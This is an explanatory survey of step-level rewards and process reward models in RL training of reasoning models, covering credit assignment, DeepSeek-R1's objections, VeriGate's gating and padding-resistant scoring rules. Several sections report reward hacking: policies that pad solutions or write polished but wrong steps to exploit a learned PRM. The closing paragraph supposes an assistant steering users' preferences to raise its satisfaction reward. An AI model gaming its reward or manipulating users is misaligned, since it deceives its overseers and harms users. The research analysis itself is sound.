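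Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid step reward, meaning that the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true return. They also give a two-step example in which Q-values select the wrong policy, retold here as a mathematics problem. The first step is a choice between algebra and trial and error, and the second is a choice between working carefully and working hastily. Algebra always succeeds if done carefully and never if done hastily. Trial and error succeeds two times in three if done carefully and half the time if done hastily. The model that writes the continuations always picks algebra and works hastily.

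| Solution | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| algebra, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| algebra, hasty | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| trial and error, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| trial and error, hasty | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on summed Q-values chooses trial and error and fails a third of the time. The first step's Q-value includes the success expected later, and the second step's Q-value counts that success again. Advantages subtract the success already counted at the earlier step. They are the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is μ's expected return. The shaping terms cancel when summed, so each total equals the true return minus the return of μ. In this example μ always fails, so the last column equals the true chances.

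The problem comes from adding up the Q-values. An algorithm that uses them only to pick the best next step never does worse than μ. It would also choose trial and error here, improving μ's success rate from 0 to 2/3. Fresh rollouts from the improved policy would then show that careful algebra is better.

The theorem guarantees the right goal for any μ, but it doesn't guarantee useful guidance. If μ fails after every possible first step, all first steps have an advantage of zero, and the reward arrives only at the end, as with outcome labels. The theorem also allows for errors in the estimated advantages, but the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the horizon.

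### What happens when a policy trains on step scores

A reward model that ranks finished solutions only has to be accurate on the solutions it is given. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in whatever way raises the score, so it will eventually produce solutions that the reward model scores incorrectly.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on verified outcomes, gives three reasons for not using a process reward model (PRM). First, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it was hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to counter it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs are good at reranking solutions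 and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

Later papers repeat these objections. *ConsensusBench* (2026) adds that PRMs often generalise poorly to kinds of steps they weren't trained on, and that they reward a token for agreeing with an annotated solution whether or not it helped to reach the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step judge makes the reward gameable again, a problem that verified outcomes had removed.

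In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small Qwen models with GRPO, replacing the verifier's reward with the product of a PRM's step scores. In a run on hard problems, the PRM's reward rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The solutions were long and neatly structured but contained basic errors. At the end of the run, they averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from a different one, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to the first PRM. That PRM was already less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

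If most step scores are positive, padding a solution raises their sum, as also happens with sums over tokens. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can make training unstable and produce needlessly long reasoning chains unless some constraint applies to the whole solution.

Jie Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace the sum with a minimum, so that a step's value is the lowest score among the steps still to come. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and the policy then learns to add five harmless steps that score 0.9 each:

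| Rule | Original solution | With five added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the minimum is unaffected by the padding, and raising it requires fixing the bad step or rewriting it so that the PRM no longer detects the error. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on sums collapsed almost at once, while a model trained with the minimum matched verifier-only training in about 30% as many updates. The minimum reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and adding verified outcomes for a tenth of the problems reduced it further.

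### Letting the verified answer take priority

A model trained on outcomes alone learns nothing from the reward when every solution in a GRPO group is wrong, because all their advantages are zero. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a group of eight solutions contains no right answer 85% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of one set of training problems and on 82.9% of a harder set. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

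VeriGate uses the PRM only for these groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it trains with ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, each step receives the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the solution. VeriGate then normalizes these sums by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A step's credit therefore depends on the quality of that step and those after it, compared with the other attempts at the same problem.

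The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, as percentages of problems solved. The last column averages six benchmarks:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
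| VeriGate's step scores for every group | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters more than how the method divides up its scores. Even the crude product, which performs very badly without this gate, slightly beats the verifier-only baseline with it. VeriGate's more careful step scores do worse than the verifier alone when the gate is removed.

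The total gain is modest, averaging 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the one with 7 billion parameters. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. The bigger model's largest relative gain, about 50% on the AIME contest, is one more problem solved out of 30. With the smaller model, Dr.GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO and uses only outcomes, averaged 26.6 and beat VeriGate on MATH-500 with a score of 44.4. Using the PRM product alone hardly hurt the bigger model, which scored within 1.3 points of GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and 3.3 points lower on AIME.

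Subtracting the group average prevents one kind of reward hacking. If a stylistic trick raises all the sums in a group by the same amount, the advantages do not change. It does not prevent padding, because a longer solution has more scores left to add up. Suppose the PRM gives every step 0.5, and one solution has two steps while another has four. The sums are 1 and 0.5 for the short solution and 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the long one, with an average of 1.08. Training then makes the first step of the long solution more likely and that of the short one less likely, although the PRM scored both steps equally. The gate limits how often this can happen but does not remove the incentive.

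Other designs avoid a learned judge. *ConsensusBench* splits the outcome into intermediate results that a program can check the same way it checks the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has the model compose programs from building blocks with declared input and output types, and checks each step against those types. Such checks are hard to exploit, but they need tasks with checkable intermediate results. Type checks are also limited because they can confirm that a step produced a number, but not that the number is right.

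When a reliable verifier exists and the aim is to train a model to answer correctly, current evidence therefore favours using the verified outcome as the main reward and adding step scores where the outcome provides no signal. The comparison by Fanconi and colleagues also supports this, because one score per solution usually beat a score for every token.

### When the steps matter in themselves

All these comparisons measure how often the final answer is right, but sometimes people also need sound reasoning. A pupil learns little from a worked solution whose steps are wrong, even if its answer is right. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that outcome rewards can reinforce faulty reasoning in agents too, if it happens to lead to a correct result. The 2022 and 2023 papers also give a safety reason for studying step feedback: it rewards reasoning that people understand and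 approve of, whereas outcome rewards leave a model free to reach a high score by any means.

In mathematics this difference is small, because bad steps rarely help. Uesato and colleagues expect it to be larger elsewhere. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause the change. This works only if the ratings judge the action itself. Step scores derived from rollouts measure how often an action leads to a good outcome, so they would reward successful manipulation just as an outcome label does.
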